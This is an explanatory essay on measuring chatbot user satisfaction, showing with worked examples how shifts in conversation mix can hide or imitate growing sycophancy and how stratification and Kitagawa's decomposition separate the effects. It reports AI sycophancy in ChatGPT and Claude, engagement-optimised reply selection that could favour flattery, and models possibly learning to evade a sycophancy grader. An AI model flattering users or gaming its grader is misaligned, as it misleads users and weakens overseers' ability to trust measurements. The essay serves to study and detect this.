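People also differ in how they use a scale. Survey researchers use the term "response style" for a tendency to answer in a certain way regardless of the question. *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales Among East Asian and North American Students* (Chen, Lee and Stevenson, 1995) found that students in Japan and Taiwan chose the midpoint of a scale more often than students in Canada and the United States. American students chose the extremes more often than any other group.

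Thumbs buttons have no midpoint, so someone who would have chosen the midpoint on a survey has to pick a side or leave the answer unrated. Differences in response style can therefore change the feedback rate, approval or both. Suppose that 80% of users are satisfied in each of two countries. In one, satisfied users click twice as often as dissatisfied users, so approval is 89%. In the other, dissatisfied users click twice as often, so approval is 67%. If a tenth of all ratings moved from the first country to the second, overall approval would fall by 2.2 points.

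There is little direct evidence of how large such differences are for chatbots. Cooper and Zafiroglu found an association between respondents' region and whether they had left written comments, but otherwise demographic groups gave broadly similar types of feedback. Their sample was mostly young and European, and did not represent ChatGPT users in general or those in any one country.

Measures based on follow-up messages have the same weakness, because some people thank a chatbot and others just type the next request. Two studies compared such feedback in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations from a website where people try out different language models. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) found feedback in 485 of 1,000 WildChat conversations with more than one turn and in 454 of 1,000 from LMSYS, and treats the two results as consistent.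 But *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), which has annotations for every piece of feedback in a smaller sample, found it more often in WildChat at every point in the conversation, with around six pieces per conversation compared with around three in LMSYS.

Both results can be right, because two groups may have similar proportions of users who give some feedback while one group gives it much more often. A metric that counts conversations would then show almost no difference between the groups, but a metric that counts messages would give extra weight to the group that gives feedback more often.

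### Newcomers and long-standing users

Long-time users are the ones who chose to stay, so a survey of active users can overstate satisfaction. *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (2023) gives an example in which 60% of all users are satisfied, and dissatisfied users are 30 percentage points less likely to return. A survey of the users still active then finds 68% satisfied.

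If 60 of 100 users are satisfied and all of them return, but 12 of the 40 dissatisfied users leave, 88 users remain. The share of satisfied users rises from 60% to 68%, although nobody's opinion has changed.

Growth in users has the opposite effect. If 88 newcomers join the 88 users who stayed, and 60% of the newcomers are satisfied, overall satisfaction falls to 64%. The chatbot's quality can therefore seem to decline after a successful advertising campaign and improve in a month without new users.

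The size of the effect depends on how strongly dissatisfaction drives people away. In *Reading Between the Lines*, the developers who stopped using the assistant had written more negative messages in the preceding weeks than those who continued. The correlation was only 0.15, and employees may keep using an internal tool they dislike. Users of a consumer chatbot can more easily switch to a competitor.

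Experience also changes how people use an assistant. *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* describes users who learn an assistant's limits and adapt their requests to them. Their success rate can then rise even if the assistant hasn't improved, partly because they have stopped asking for things they still want. On ChatGPT, the groups that signed up earliest have consistently sent more messages per active user, so any average over messages gives the experienced users who remain more weight than their share of users.

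Satisfaction can fall as a chatbot becomes familiar. In *Can We Be Friends with Mitsuku?* (Croes and Antheunis, 2021), 118 people talked to the social chatbot Mitsuku seven times over three weeks, and their ratings of the interaction declined as the novelty wore off. Mitsuku was much less capable than current chatbots, so the speed of the decline may not apply to them.

A change in users may have contributed to a drop in BlenderBot 3's ratings. In an early evaluation of the larger version, users rated about 7% of its messages, and 57% of those ratings were thumbs-up. In the data from launch to mid-November 2022, users rated about 4% of messages, and about half of those ratings were thumbs-up. Both figures could have fallen because the novelty faded or because the users were different. Meta had used a small advertising campaign to attract the first users, and the later data include only people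 who agreed to share their conversations. Meta may also have adjusted the system in between.

### What conversation length measures

Average conversation length differs greatly between products. Conversations average about 2 user messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M, 5.7 with Google's coding assistant and 11 with BlenderBot 3. Xu and colleagues give 22.9 for BlenderBot because they also count the bot's messages. These averages shouldn't be used to rank the three by quality, because people visit a testing site like the one behind LMSYS-Chat-1M to try a prompt or two, while they visited BlenderBot to talk.

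Even within one product, a long conversation can be a bad sign. At Google, conversations with negative sentiment averaged about 10 user messages, compared with 6 for positive and 4 for neutral ones. *Reading Between the Lines* suggests that long conversations may mean developers are struggling with a problem. Part of the difference may also come from the scoring method. A conversation's score is the average of its messages' scores, so one complaint makes an otherwise neutral conversation negative, and a longer conversation has more chances to contain one.

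In the longest conversations that Sharma and colleagues describe, users were absorbed rather than stuck. One group asked Claude for ready-made romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, coming back for the next line as soon as they had sent the last. Another consulted it compulsively over 40 to more than 300 exchanges, about matters ranging from legal problems to whether to shower or eat first. Many of these users would probably have rated their conversations well, but the length of those conversations is a reason for concern.

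Such conversations are rare, but they have a large effect on the mean. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe reliance in 3,850 of the 1.5 million conversations they analysed, or about 0.26%. If these averaged 100 user messages, which is only an assumption, doubling their number would raise the mean for all conversations by about a quarter of a message. On a product with a mean of 5 user messages, that is a 5% rise from a change in about one conversation in 400.

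Ordinary changes in the mix have larger effects. Suppose that 70% of conversations are lookups with 2 user messages and 30% are personal talks with 12. The mean length is

$$0.7 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 12 = 5$$

If the shares change to 60% and 40%, the mean rises by 20% to 6, although no lookup or talk has become longer. The median stays at 2 because more than half of the conversations are still lookups. A median is less affected by a few extreme conversations, but here it misses a real change in how people use the product.

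Conversation length also affects satisfaction measures that rely on follow-up messages, because these measures miss users who get the right answer at once and leave. At Google, a third of conversations consisted of a single user message, and the researchers had to exclude them. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, conversations that contained feedback averaged 5.5 turns, and the feedback came at turn 3.1 on average.

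In the example above, each lookup has one follow-up message and each personal talk has eleven. The talks are 30% of conversations but supply 83% of the messages from which a classifier could infer satisfaction. When their share rises to 40%, they supply 88%. If a company averages over messages, its satisfaction figure mostly reflects personal talks, even though most conversations are lookups.

Some companies have nevertheless treated conversation length as a goal. In 2023, Chai Research, which runs an app for talking to chatbot characters, published *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine and colleagues). The company used signals from users' conversations to train a reward model, a second model that scores possible replies. The chatbot generated several replies at a time, and the system rejected those with low scores. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000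 new users, this method increased mean conversation length by up to 70% and retention by more than 30%.

Because these were A/B tests, the selected replies must have kept people talking, rather than a change in the mix. On an entertainment app, a longer chat may well mean the user enjoyed it more. But a system that picks replies for engagement could also favour flattery or make it harder to stop, and these effects can't be distinguished from better conversation by length or retention.

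## How a changing mix hides or imitates growing sycophancy

Users approve of some kinds of conversation far more than others, so a change in the mix can raise overall approval when the model hasn't changed. It can also lower overall approval while the model becomes more sycophantic. An example with two strata shows both effects.

### Two kinds of conversation

In period 1, 60% of a chatbot's rated conversations are technical and 40% are personal. Users approve of 70% of the technical ones and 85% of the personal ones, so overall approval is

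$$0.6 \times 70\% + 0.4 \times 85\% = 76\%$$

Now suppose a popular video brings in people who want to talk about their lives, and personal conversations grow to 60% of rated conversations. The model and the approval rate for each kind of conversation stay the same, but overall approval rises to 79%. Someone who remembers the GPT-4o update of April 2025 could easily mistake this rise for growing flattery.

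Suppose instead that an update leads the model to flatter people more in personal conversations, and approval of those conversations rises from 85% to 90%. In the same weeks, many programmers sign up, and technical work grows to 80% of rated conversations. Overall approval falls to 74%.

| | Technical: share | Technical: approval | Personal: share | Personal: approval | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
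| Period 1 | 60% | 70% | 40% | 85% | 76% |
| Period 2, imitation | 40% | 70% | 60% | 85% | 79% |
| Period 2, hiding | 80% | 70% | 20% | 90% | 74% |

A changing mix is more dangerous when it hides growing sycophancy than when it imitates it. A team that sees approval drop by two points may conclude that users find the new version worse and try to win them back by training harder on their ratings, which could make the sycophancy worse.

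If technical work had grown to only 70% of rated conversations, overall approval would have stayed at 76%, and nobody would have had a reason to look further.

The table shows shares of rated conversations, which can change even when the traffic doesn't. If a new feedback button in the code window led technical users in period 1 to rate twice as often, whether satisfied or not, technical conversations would make up 75% of the rated ones and overall approval would fall to about 74%.

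### Simpson's paradox

The hiding case is close to Simpson's paradox, which the statistician Edward Simpson described in 1951. In the paradox, a comparison comes out one way in every subgroup and the opposite way in the total. Technical approval didn't change in the hiding case, so only one of the two subgroups moved against the total. If technical approval had also risen, to 71%, the case would be a full example of the paradox, because approval would be up in both kinds of conversation and overall approval would still fall, from 76% to 74.8%.

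A changing mix can also make sycophancy appear to grow while approval of each kind of conversation falls. For example, if approval of both kinds fell by one percentage point while personal conversations grew to 60% of the total, overall approval would rise from 76% to 78%.

The reversal happens because the total is an average weighted by each stratum's share, and those shares change between the periods. It also requires approval rates to differ between strata.

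The 74% in the hiding case is the correct proportion of positive ratings for that period, and it may help the company forecast how many people will cancel their subscriptions. But it is a poor guide to whether the model has started treating people differently. To judge that, the company has to compare personal conversations across the two periods, where positive ratings rose from 85% to 90%.

### Kitagawa's decomposition

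Demographers have the same problem when they compare death rates. A country with many old people can have more deaths per thousand inhabitants than a younger country, even if its people are less likely to die at every age. Evelyn Kitagawa's 1955 paper *Components of a Difference Between Two Rates* gives a method for dividing the difference between two overall rates into a part due to the mix of groups and a part due to the rates within each group.

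As before, let $p_t(k)$ be the share of stratum $k$ in period $t$, $m_t(k)$ its approval rate, and $M_t$ the overall approval rate. Then

$$\text{mix effect} = \sum_k \left[p_2(k)-p_1(k)\right]\frac{m_1(k)+m_2(k)}{2}$$

$$\text{within-stratum effect} = \sum_k \left[m_2(k)-m_1(k)\right]\frac{p_1(k)+p_2(k)}{2}$$

The mix effect multiplies each stratum's change in share by its average approval over the two periods. The within-stratum effect multiplies each stratum's change in approval by its average share. When you expand and add the two effects, the cross terms cancel and leave $\sum_k p_2(k)\,m_2(k) - \sum_k p_1(k)\,m_1(k)$, which is $M_2 - M_1$, so the split has no remainder.

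In the hiding case, technical conversations gained 20 percentage points of share and averaged 70% approval, while personal conversations lost 20 points and averaged 87.5%:

$$\text{mix effect} = 0.2 \times 70 - 0.2 \times 87.5 = -3.5 \text{ points}$$

Only personal approval changed, by 5 points, and personal conversations averaged 30% of the ratings:

$$\text{within-stratum effect} = 5 \times 0.3 = +1.5 \text{ points}$$

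The mix effect and the within-stratum effect add up to the observed fall of 2 points. In the imitation case, the mix effect is +3 points and the within-stratum effect is zero.

Averaging the two periods is a convention. The company could instead value the change in mix at the old approval rates and the change in approval at the new shares, or the other way round:

| Method | Mix effect | Within-stratum effect |
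|---|---|---|
| Old approval rates, new shares | −3 | +1 |
| New approval rates, old shares | −4 | +2 |
| Averages of both periods (Kitagawa) | −3.5 | +1.5 |

All three are exact and show that approval rose within the strata while the changing mix lowered the total. The size of each effect is less certain than its sign, because part of the change comes from the mix and the approval rates changing together. Kitagawa's averages split that part equally between the two effects.

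To see how much each stratum contributes to the mix effect, it's better to measure its approval rate against the overall average, here 75% for the two periods together. The raw terms, +14 for technical conversations and −17.5 for personal ones, mean little separately. The technical term is large and positive just because the share of those conversations grew, although they have the lower approval rate. Subtracting the same number from every approval rate leaves the total mix effect unchanged, because the changes in share add up to zero. Technical conversations then contribute $0.2 \times (70-75) = -1$ point and personal conversations $-0.2 \times (87.5-75) = -2.5$ points. Both contributions are negative because technical conversations, which have below-average approval, gained share from personal conversations, which have above-average approval.

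### What the decomposition can miss

In the hiding case, a shift from recipes to break-ups within personal conversations could produce the whole within-stratum effect. Suppose that in period 1, half of personal conversations were about recipes, with 75% approval, and half were about break-ups, with 95%, for an average of 85%. If three quarters are about break-ups in period 2, personal approval rises to 90%, even though the model and the approval rate for each topic are unchanged. When personal conversations are split into these two topics, the whole change is a mix effect, and the +1.5 points that looked like a change in the model disappear.

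The within-stratum effect can also be tiny when the problem is serious, because each stratum's change is weighted by its share of ratings. Chatterji and colleagues classed only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages as Relationships and Personal Reflection. If a more flattering model raised approval in that category by 10 points, overall approval would rise by about 0.2 points. Moving 2% of ratings between two topics whose approval differs by 10 points has the same effect, and the mix can easily change that much in a month. A company worried about flattery in personal conversations should look at those strata separately, as well as at the sum.

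### ChatGPT's rising satisfaction

The same arithmetic can be applied roughly to ChatGPT. Between late 2024 and July 2025, its ratio of Good to Bad exchanges rose from about 3 to more than 4, which means the Good share of labelled exchanges rose from 75% to about 80%. The topics changed a good deal around the same time, so the new mix could in principle have produced the rise.

For Technical Help and Multimedia, Chatterji and colleagues give both the ratios and the shares of messages. Measured against an overall average of 77.5%, these two topics contribute as follows:

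| Topic | Change in share of messages | Good share of labelled exchanges | Difference from average | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical Help | −7 points | 73% | −4.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Multimedia | +5 points | 63% | −14.5 points | −0.7 points |

Technical Help scores below average, so its shrinking share raised overall satisfaction, but Multimedia's growing share lowered it by more. On their own, these two changes would have lowered satisfaction by about 0.4 points, but it actually rose by about 5.

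Among the other topics, Writing lost 12 points of share, Seeking Information gained 10, and Self-Expression and unclassified messages together gained about 4. Self-Expression has the highest ratio and Technical Help and Multimedia have the lowest, so the ratios for Writing and Seeking Information must lie between 73% and 88%. It seems reasonable to assume the same of unclassified messages. This range limits how much the exact ratios matter.

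The change in topics would have raised satisfaction most, by about 1.5 points, if Writing scored as low as Technical Help and every topic that grew, apart from Multimedia, scored as high as Self-Expression. At the other extreme, it would have lowered satisfaction by about 2.2 points. So at least 3.5 of the 5 points seem to have come from changes within topics.

This estimate has several weaknesses:

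- The dates don't match. The topic shares compare mid-2024 with mid-2025, but the rise in satisfaction began in late 2024, so some of the change in topics came too early to explain it. Multimedia probably did most of its growing inside the window, since OpenAI launched GPT-4o image generation on 25 March 2025.
- The ratios for each topic are averages over the period from May 2024 to June 2025. Kitagawa's formula calls for the average of the first and last values, so this is a fair substitute, but the period averages lean towards 2025, when people sent far more messages.
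- The topic shares cover all messages, while the ratios cover only exchanges that the classifier could label Good or Bad. If people who look up a fact tend to leave without replying, the growth of Seeking Information had less effect on measured satisfaction than on traffic.

None of these seems large enough to overturn the conclusion. Technical Help and Self-Expression are about 15 points apart, so about a third of all labelled exchanges would have had to move from one level to the other to produce a 5-point rise, and even more to offset the growth of Multimedia.

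The classifier's errors matter less here than they did for comparing topics. If its error rates are the same in every topic and both periods, correcting for them using estimates from thumbs ratings multiplies every difference by about 2.5. The rise becomes about 12 points and the contribution of Technical Help and Multimedia about −1 point, so their relative sizes stay the same.

Dividing the messages a different way gives a similar result. The share of Asking messages, which score higher than the rest, grew by 5 to 6 points. If they scored 15 points higher, which is a guess, this growth would have raised the average score by about 0.8 points. Some of that increase may overlap with the effect of the change in topics, because Seeking Information consists mostly of questions.

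So ChatGPT's users probably did become more satisfied with the same broad kinds of conversation. One possible reason is that OpenAI released o3-mini, o3, o4-mini and o3-pro during those months. Users may also have learned what the chatbot was good at. The sycophantic GPT-4o update can't explain a lasting rise, because OpenAI withdrew it within days. But the versions before and after it may also have flattered people somewhat, and a satisfaction ratio can't show how much of the rise came from flattery.

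### Why sycophancy needs its own measure

Even within a stratum, approval may rise because answers are better or only because they are more pleasing. The hiding case assumed that flattery raised personal approval by 5 points. The same rise could have come from replies that used what users had said earlier and included sensible questions before giving advice.

A company can tell these apart by having people or another model judge which answers in a sample are sycophantic. The rate of sycophantic answers also helps estimate how much of the rise in approval came from flattery. Suppose flattering answers rose from 10% to 30% of personal conversations, and users approve of flattering answers 15 points more often than of other answers. The extra flattery would account for $0.2 \times 15 = 3$ of the 5 points. This is another mix effect, with flattering and non-flattering answers as the strata.

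The remaining 2 points could come from better answers or from flattery too mild for the grader to flag. The 15-point gap may also be misleading, because people who get flattering answers may differ from people who don't. Someone who arrives in a good mood with a finished poem is likely both to receive praise and to press thumbs-up.

### Sycophancy by topic on Claude

The best published figures on how sycophancy varies by topic come from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). Anthropic randomly sampled 1 million Claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, leaving about 639,000. In roughly 6% of these, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Anthropic then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade these conversations on whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion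 to their merit, and spoke frankly.

| Topic of guidance | Share of guidance conversations | Share with sycophantic behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Relationships | 12% | 25% |
| Spirituality | not given | 38% |
| All nine topics together | 100% | 9% |

The most common topics were health and wellness (27%) and careers (26%). Relationships came third, but Claude was sycophantic in a quarter of those conversations, so they made up about a third of all sycophantic conversations. The sycophancy rate was 9% overall and about 7% with relationships excluded.

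The overall 9% therefore depends heavily on what people ask about. If relationship questions doubled to 24% of guidance conversations and the other topics shrank in proportion, the overall rate would rise to about 11% even if the model stayed the same. A company that tracked only the overall rate would see an increase of nearly a quarter. Conversely, if Claude became sycophantic in 30% of relationship conversations instead of 25%, but those conversations fell to 8% of the total, the overall rate would drop slightly, to 8.7%. A changing mix of topics can therefore hide or imitate growing sycophancy in a direct measure, just as it can in approval.

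The share of all Claude's conversations that are both about guidance and sycophantic also depends on how often people ask for guidance. That share was about 0.5%, and it would rise by half if guidance grew from 6% to 9% of conversations, even if Claude were no more sycophantic when giving it.

The measured differences between topics also depend on the grader. Anthropic checked a small subset by hand, using conversations that users had agreed to share, and acknowledges that the grader may misjudge some conversations. Spirituality seems especially hard to grade, because one reader may see excessive agreement where another sees respect for someone's faith. If the grader is stricter about some topics than others, a change in the mix of topics will change the measured rate even if Claude is equally sycophantic in all of them.

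### Does pushback explain the difference?

Anthropic looked for reasons why Claude was more sycophantic about relationships and emphasised two findings. People pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other topics. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without.

Kitagawa's method can compare two topics as well as two periods, and it suggests that more frequent pushback explains very little of the roughly 18-point gap in sycophancy rates between relationships and the other topics. If pushback raises the rate by 9 points in every topic, then 6 percentage points more pushback adds $0.06 \times 9$, or about half a point. Almost all of the gap must then come from higher rates among conversations with the same amount of pushback. Perhaps Claude gives way more easily when the argument is about someone's partner, or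 perhaps it sides with the user before any argument begins.

The 9-point difference isn't a clean estimate of the effect of pushback either. People have little reason to push back if Claude agrees with them from the start, so the conversations without pushback include some of the most agreeable answers. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. If about 16% of conversations include pushback, rates of 18% with pushback and 9% without it give an overall rate of about 10%. The published overall rate is 9%, and rounding doesn't fully explain the difference.

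### Rare behaviour

Some harmful patterns are too rare to track by stratum without very large samples. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorting users' beliefs in fewer than one in a thousand Claude.ai conversations. At one in a thousand, a sample of 10,000 would contain about 10 cases, and chance could easily produce anything from 4 to 16. If a company divided those cases among nine topics, most topics would have one case or none, and it couldn't tell a change in the model from a change in the mix. To do so, it would have to grade hundreds of thousands of conversations or sample more heavily from the topics where the behaviour is most common.

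### Sycophancy on ChatGPT's live traffic

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI began publishing direct measurements of sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, compares the most recent version of GPT-4o with gpt-5-main, the fast model that answered most questions in ChatGPT when GPT-5 launched. OpenAI graded a random sample of answers to real users in early A/B tests and found that sycophancy was 69% less common with gpt-5-main among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

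Because an A/B test assigns similar users to both models, a change in the mix can't explain these falls. They also imply that GPT-4o was sycophantic three to four times as often as gpt-5-main, even after OpenAI had withdrawn the worst version of GPT-4o. This makes it more plausible that some of the satisfaction measured on ChatGPT before August 2025 came from flattery, but it doesn't show that flattery was increasing.

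OpenAI published only relative changes, so a fall of 69% could mean from 10% of answers to about 3%, or from 1% to 0.3%. The results were also preliminary. During training, OpenAI had rewarded the GPT-5 models for low scores from a sycophancy grader. If it used the same grader for the A/B test, some of the improvement may only reflect the models avoiding the kinds of sycophancy that grader detects.

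The published reductions apply to one model, but ChatGPT with GPT-5 used several. A router sent each question to either the fast model, gpt-5-main, or a slower reasoning model, based on the type of conversation, its complexity and other signals, and OpenAI kept training the router on new data. If the router began sending more coding problems to the reasoning model, personal questions would make up a larger share of what gpt-5-main answered. Its sycophancy rate could then rise even though neither the model nor the users had changed.

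### Fixed test sets have a mix too

OpenAI also tested the models on a fixed set of messages that resembled production traffic and could provoke a bad answer. GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, gpt-5-main 0.052 and the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking 0.040, where lower is better. The score for gpt-5-main is 64% lower than GPT-4o's, close to the reductions on live traffic. A fixed set has the advantage of keeping the mix the same for every model.

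However, its scores don't estimate how often users encounter the behaviour. OpenAI built its tests on mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models didn't yet handle well, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that the error rates don't represent average production traffic. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, but it measured this by having the models continue conversations in which earlier versions had already been sycophantic. Those rates can't be compared with the 25% from ordinary conversations.

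The mix of conversations that a test's designers choose can even determine whether the overall sycophancy rate rises or falls. Suppose a new version lowers sycophancy from 25% to 15% in relationship conversations but raises it from 38% to 50% in conversations about spirituality. On a test set divided equally between the two, the overall rate rises from 31.5% to 32.5%. On a set with four relationship conversations for every one about spirituality, it falls from 27.6% to 22%.

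## Stratification: comparing the same kinds of conversation

Unlike the designers of a test set, a company can't decide what its users ask about, but it can compare conversations of the same kind from two periods and then average the results, giving each kind the same weight in both periods. Statisticians call the comparison within groups stratification and the averaging standardisation.

In the case where a change in the mix of conversations hid an improvement, approval of personal conversations rose from 85% to 90%, but overall approval fell from 76% to 74% because technical conversations grew from 60% to 80% of the rated ones. Stratification shows the improvement because it measures approval separately for each kind of conversation.

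### From features to a standardised rate

A company first chooses the features that define its strata. Topic is usually one, and country, subscription plan, device and length of membership are often worth including. The company must have recorded each feature the same way in both periods. Each feature should also describe the user or the request, not the model's behaviour. Conversation length is unsuitable because a more flattering model may keep people talking.

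Next, the company labels the conversations. Plan and country come from account records, but a language model usually assigns the topic by reading the text. Every conversation has to go into exactly one stratum, and many don't fit neatly. Anthropic's example is a conversation about trouble at work that includes advice on handling a colleague, career coaching and signs of burnout. The company can file it under its main topic or make the combination a separate stratum. If the company counts it under all three topics, the shares add up to more than 100% and the overall rate is no longer the weighted average of the strata's rates.

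The company then computes each stratum's approval rate and its uncertainty. With $n$ independent ratings and an approval rate of $m$, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n}}$$

and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side. Suppose each period in the hiding case had 10,000 ratings. Personal approval then comes from 4,000 ratings in period 1 and 2,000 in period 2, and the 5-point rise has a standard error of about 0.9 points. The true rise probably lies between 3.3 and 6.7 points. For technical conversations, the change is zero, give or take 1.5 points.

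These intervals are too narrow if some people rate many answers, because forty ratings from one person carry less information than one rating from each of forty people. The company can allow for this by resampling users instead of ratings. It draws users at random with replacement, recomputes the change, repeats this several hundred times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

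Finally, the company averages the strata with a reference mix, a fixed set of shares $q(k)$ that it uses for both periods. The change in the standardised rate is

$$\sum_k q(k)\left[m_2(k)-m_1(k)\right]$$

For the hiding case, the results are:

| Shares used | Period 1 | Period 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each period's own | 76% | 74% | −2 points |
| Old mix (60% technical, 40% personal) | 76% | 78% | +2 points |
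| New mix (80% technical, 20% personal) | 73% | 74% | +1 point |

### Choosing a reference mix

The two standardised changes differ because approval changed only in personal conversations, which make up 40% of the old mix and 20% of the new one. If approval had risen by the same number of points in both strata, the standardised change would have been the same for every reference mix.

The choice of mix can decide whether approval seems to rise or fall. If technical approval had dropped by 2 points while personal approval rose by 5, the standardised rate would have risen by 0.8 points with the old mix and fallen by 0.6 points with the new one. Both results are correct, the first for the people and requests of period 1 and the second for those of period 2.

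The choice of mix can also affect whether a change looks like chance. With 10,000 ratings in each period, the 95% interval for the change in the original hiding case runs from 0.9 to 3.1 points with the old mix, but from −0.3 to 2.3 points with the new one. A team that looked only at the second interval could dismiss the rise, although the rise in personal approval is far too large to be chance.

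A company that wants to know how an update affected its current users should use the current mix. A monthly chart needs the same reference mix for every month, because otherwise two months can differ only in their weights. The average mix over a full year is a sensible choice, since it doesn't give extra weight to exam season or the holidays. To compare just two periods, the company can use the average of their mixes. Here that average is 70% technical and 30% personal, and it gives a rise of 1.5 points, which equals Kitagawa's within-stratum effect.

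Any fixed reference mix of conversations goes out of date. About a fifth of ChatGPT's message share shifted between topics in one year, so a mix from two years ago would give a lot of weight to requests that have become less common. When a company updates its mix, it can compute the metric for a few months with both the old and new versions to show how much of any jump comes from the new weights.

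Some strata may have no earlier approval rate. If a chatbot gains image generation and image requests become a tenth of its conversations, no choice of weights can show how approval in those conversations has changed. The standardised comparison then covers only the other nine tenths, and the company has to report the new stratum separately.

The reference can also use each stratum's share of all conversations instead of its share of rated ones. Then a new feedback button that makes technical users rate twice as often no longer lowers the overall approval rate, as long as it encourages satisfied and dissatisfied users equally. However, the approval rate within each stratum still comes only from the people who chose to rate.

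A team that chooses its reference mix after seeing the results may choose the one that gives the result it wants. It is safer to fix the mix in advance, then publish each stratum's share and change, along with the overall result under at least one other mix. If the overall change is positive under one mix and negative under another, the team should report the change in each stratum instead of a single number.

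### Strata that are too coarse

A shift from recipes to break-ups within personal conversations could produce the whole rise in approval of those conversations. Splitting them into narrower topics would reveal that shift, but similar shifts can go unnoticed within the narrower topics.

We can judge the danger of a hidden shift by calculating how large it would have to be. To raise approval by 5 points, a quarter of personal conversations would have to move to topics where approval is 20 points higher, or half to topics where it is 10 points higher. Reading a hundred conversations from each period should be enough to notice a change of that size.

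A company can also split the strata further and repeat the calculation. If the within-stratum effect shrinks each time, part of it was probably a mix effect, and finer strata might remove more. If the effect barely changes after several splits along different features, a change in the model or in users' reactions becomes a more likely explanation.

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) replaces a fixed list of topics with groups learned from text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. This can separate kinds of conversation that nobody thought to define. A company that uses this method has to use the same groups for both periods. If it forms new groups every month, it may compare conversations about break-ups in May with conversations about recipes in June.

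### Strata that are too small

Nine topics, five regions, two plans and three lengths of membership make 270 strata. Ten thousand ratings would be an average of 37 per stratum, and many strata would have fewer than ten. With 37 ratings and 85% approval, the standard error is 6 percentage points, which is larger than most changes a company wants to detect.

Partial pooling is a compromise between trusting each small stratum on its own and merging them all. It moves each stratum's estimate towards the average of similar strata, and moves it further when the stratum has fewer ratings. In a simple version, the estimate is

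$$\hat m = \frac{n\,m + \kappa\,\mu}{n+\kappa}$$

where $\mu$ is the average approval of similar strata and $\kappa$ is the number of ratings that this average counts for. Suppose $\mu$ is 85% and $\kappa$ is 80. A stratum with 95% approval from 20 ratings gets an estimate of 87%, while one with 95% approval from 2,000 ratings gets 94.6%.

The company estimates $\kappa$ from the data. $\kappa$ should be smaller when the strata's true approval rates differ more, because the average is then a worse guide to any one stratum. A value of 80 suits true rates with a standard deviation of about 4 points. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* describes hierarchical Beta-Binomial models, which pool in this way, as a standard tool for estimating rates from small samples.

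With several features, analysts often use multilevel regression with poststratification. The regression predicts approval for each combination of features, for example

$$\log\frac{m_t(k)}{1-m_t(k)} = \alpha_t + a_{\text{topic}} + b_{\text{region}} + c_{t,\text{topic}}$$

Modelling the logarithm of the odds keeps every predicted rate between 0 and 100%. Here $\alpha_t$ is the general level in period $t$, $a$ and $b$ are lasting differences between topics and regions, and $c$ is a topic's additional deviation in period $t$. The model assumes that the differences in each set come from a common distribution, estimates that distribution's spread, and pulls poorly measured differences towards zero. Poststratification then averages the predicted rates, weighted by known shares, as standardisation does.

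An ordinary regression with a separate term for each combination wouldn't do this. *DEPART* (2026), which examines how language models' accuracy differs between languages, uses a multilevel model partly for this reason. Many of its combinations of language and test have only one trial, and an ordinary regression would estimate each of those combinations from that one result alone.

Partial pooling can hide growing sycophancy in rare conversations. If approval in a stratum rises from 85% to 95%, with 20 ratings in each period, the formula above gives a rise from 85% to only 87%. Shrinking the change this much is justified, because a 10-point difference between two samples of 20 is barely more than one standard error, but the pooled figure is not evidence that little has changed. Claude was sycophantic in 38% of the guidance conversations about spirituality, which may be a small stratum. For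 such topics, a company should collect more ratings or grade more answers.

Without the term $c$, the model assumes that the odds of approval change by the same factor in every topic. It therefore can't represent the hiding case, in which only personal conversations changed.

### Errors in the labels

Occasional labelling errors may seem harmless if they are equally common in both periods. But they let changes in the mix leak into the strata. Suppose that in the hiding case the classifier puts 10% of technical conversations in the personal stratum and 10% of personal ones in the technical stratum:

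| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal approval, correct labels | 85% | 90% | +5 points |
| Personal approval, with errors | 82.9% | 83.8% | about +1 point |
| Technical approval, correct labels | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Technical approval, with errors | 71.0% | 70.5% | −0.5 points |
| Standardised to the old mix, correct labels | 76% | 78% | +2 points |
| Standardised to the old mix, with errors | 76% | 76.1% | +0.1 points |

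The labeling errors hide almost all of the rise. Technical conversations make up 14% of the conversations labeled personal in period 1 and 31% in period 2, because there are more technical conversations to mislabel and fewer personal ones. Technical conversations get lower approval, so their growing share offsets most of the effect of the flattery.

An error rate of 10% isn't an especially pessimistic assumption, since the topic classifier in the ChatGPT study by Chatterji and colleagues reached a kappa of only 0.56 against human annotators.

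If the company knows the error rates from a sample labelled by hand, it can undo their effect. In period 2, thumbs-up ratings with a personal label make up 21.8% of all ratings, and thumbs-up ratings with a technical label make up 52.2%. If $P$ and $T$ are the true percentages, then

$$0.9P + 0.1T = 21.8 \qquad 0.1P + 0.9T = 52.2$$

The solution is $P = 18$ and $T = 56$. The same method shows that personal conversations really made up 20% of the ratings, so their approval was 18/20, or 90%. The correction works only if the classifier errs equally often on conversations that users liked and disliked. It also magnifies random noise, especially when the classifier is less accurate.

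Replacing the classifier between periods can produce a false change in approval. In period 1, 60% of conversations are technical and 40% are personal. If a new version of the classifier moves a sixth of the technical ones into the personal stratum, personal approval appears to drop from 85% to 82%, although every conversation and rating is the same.

The company can fix this by labeling both periods again with the same version, if it has kept the old conversations. If it plans to delete them, it should first run both versions on a sample to estimate how many conversations change strata.

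### Rated conversations on Claude

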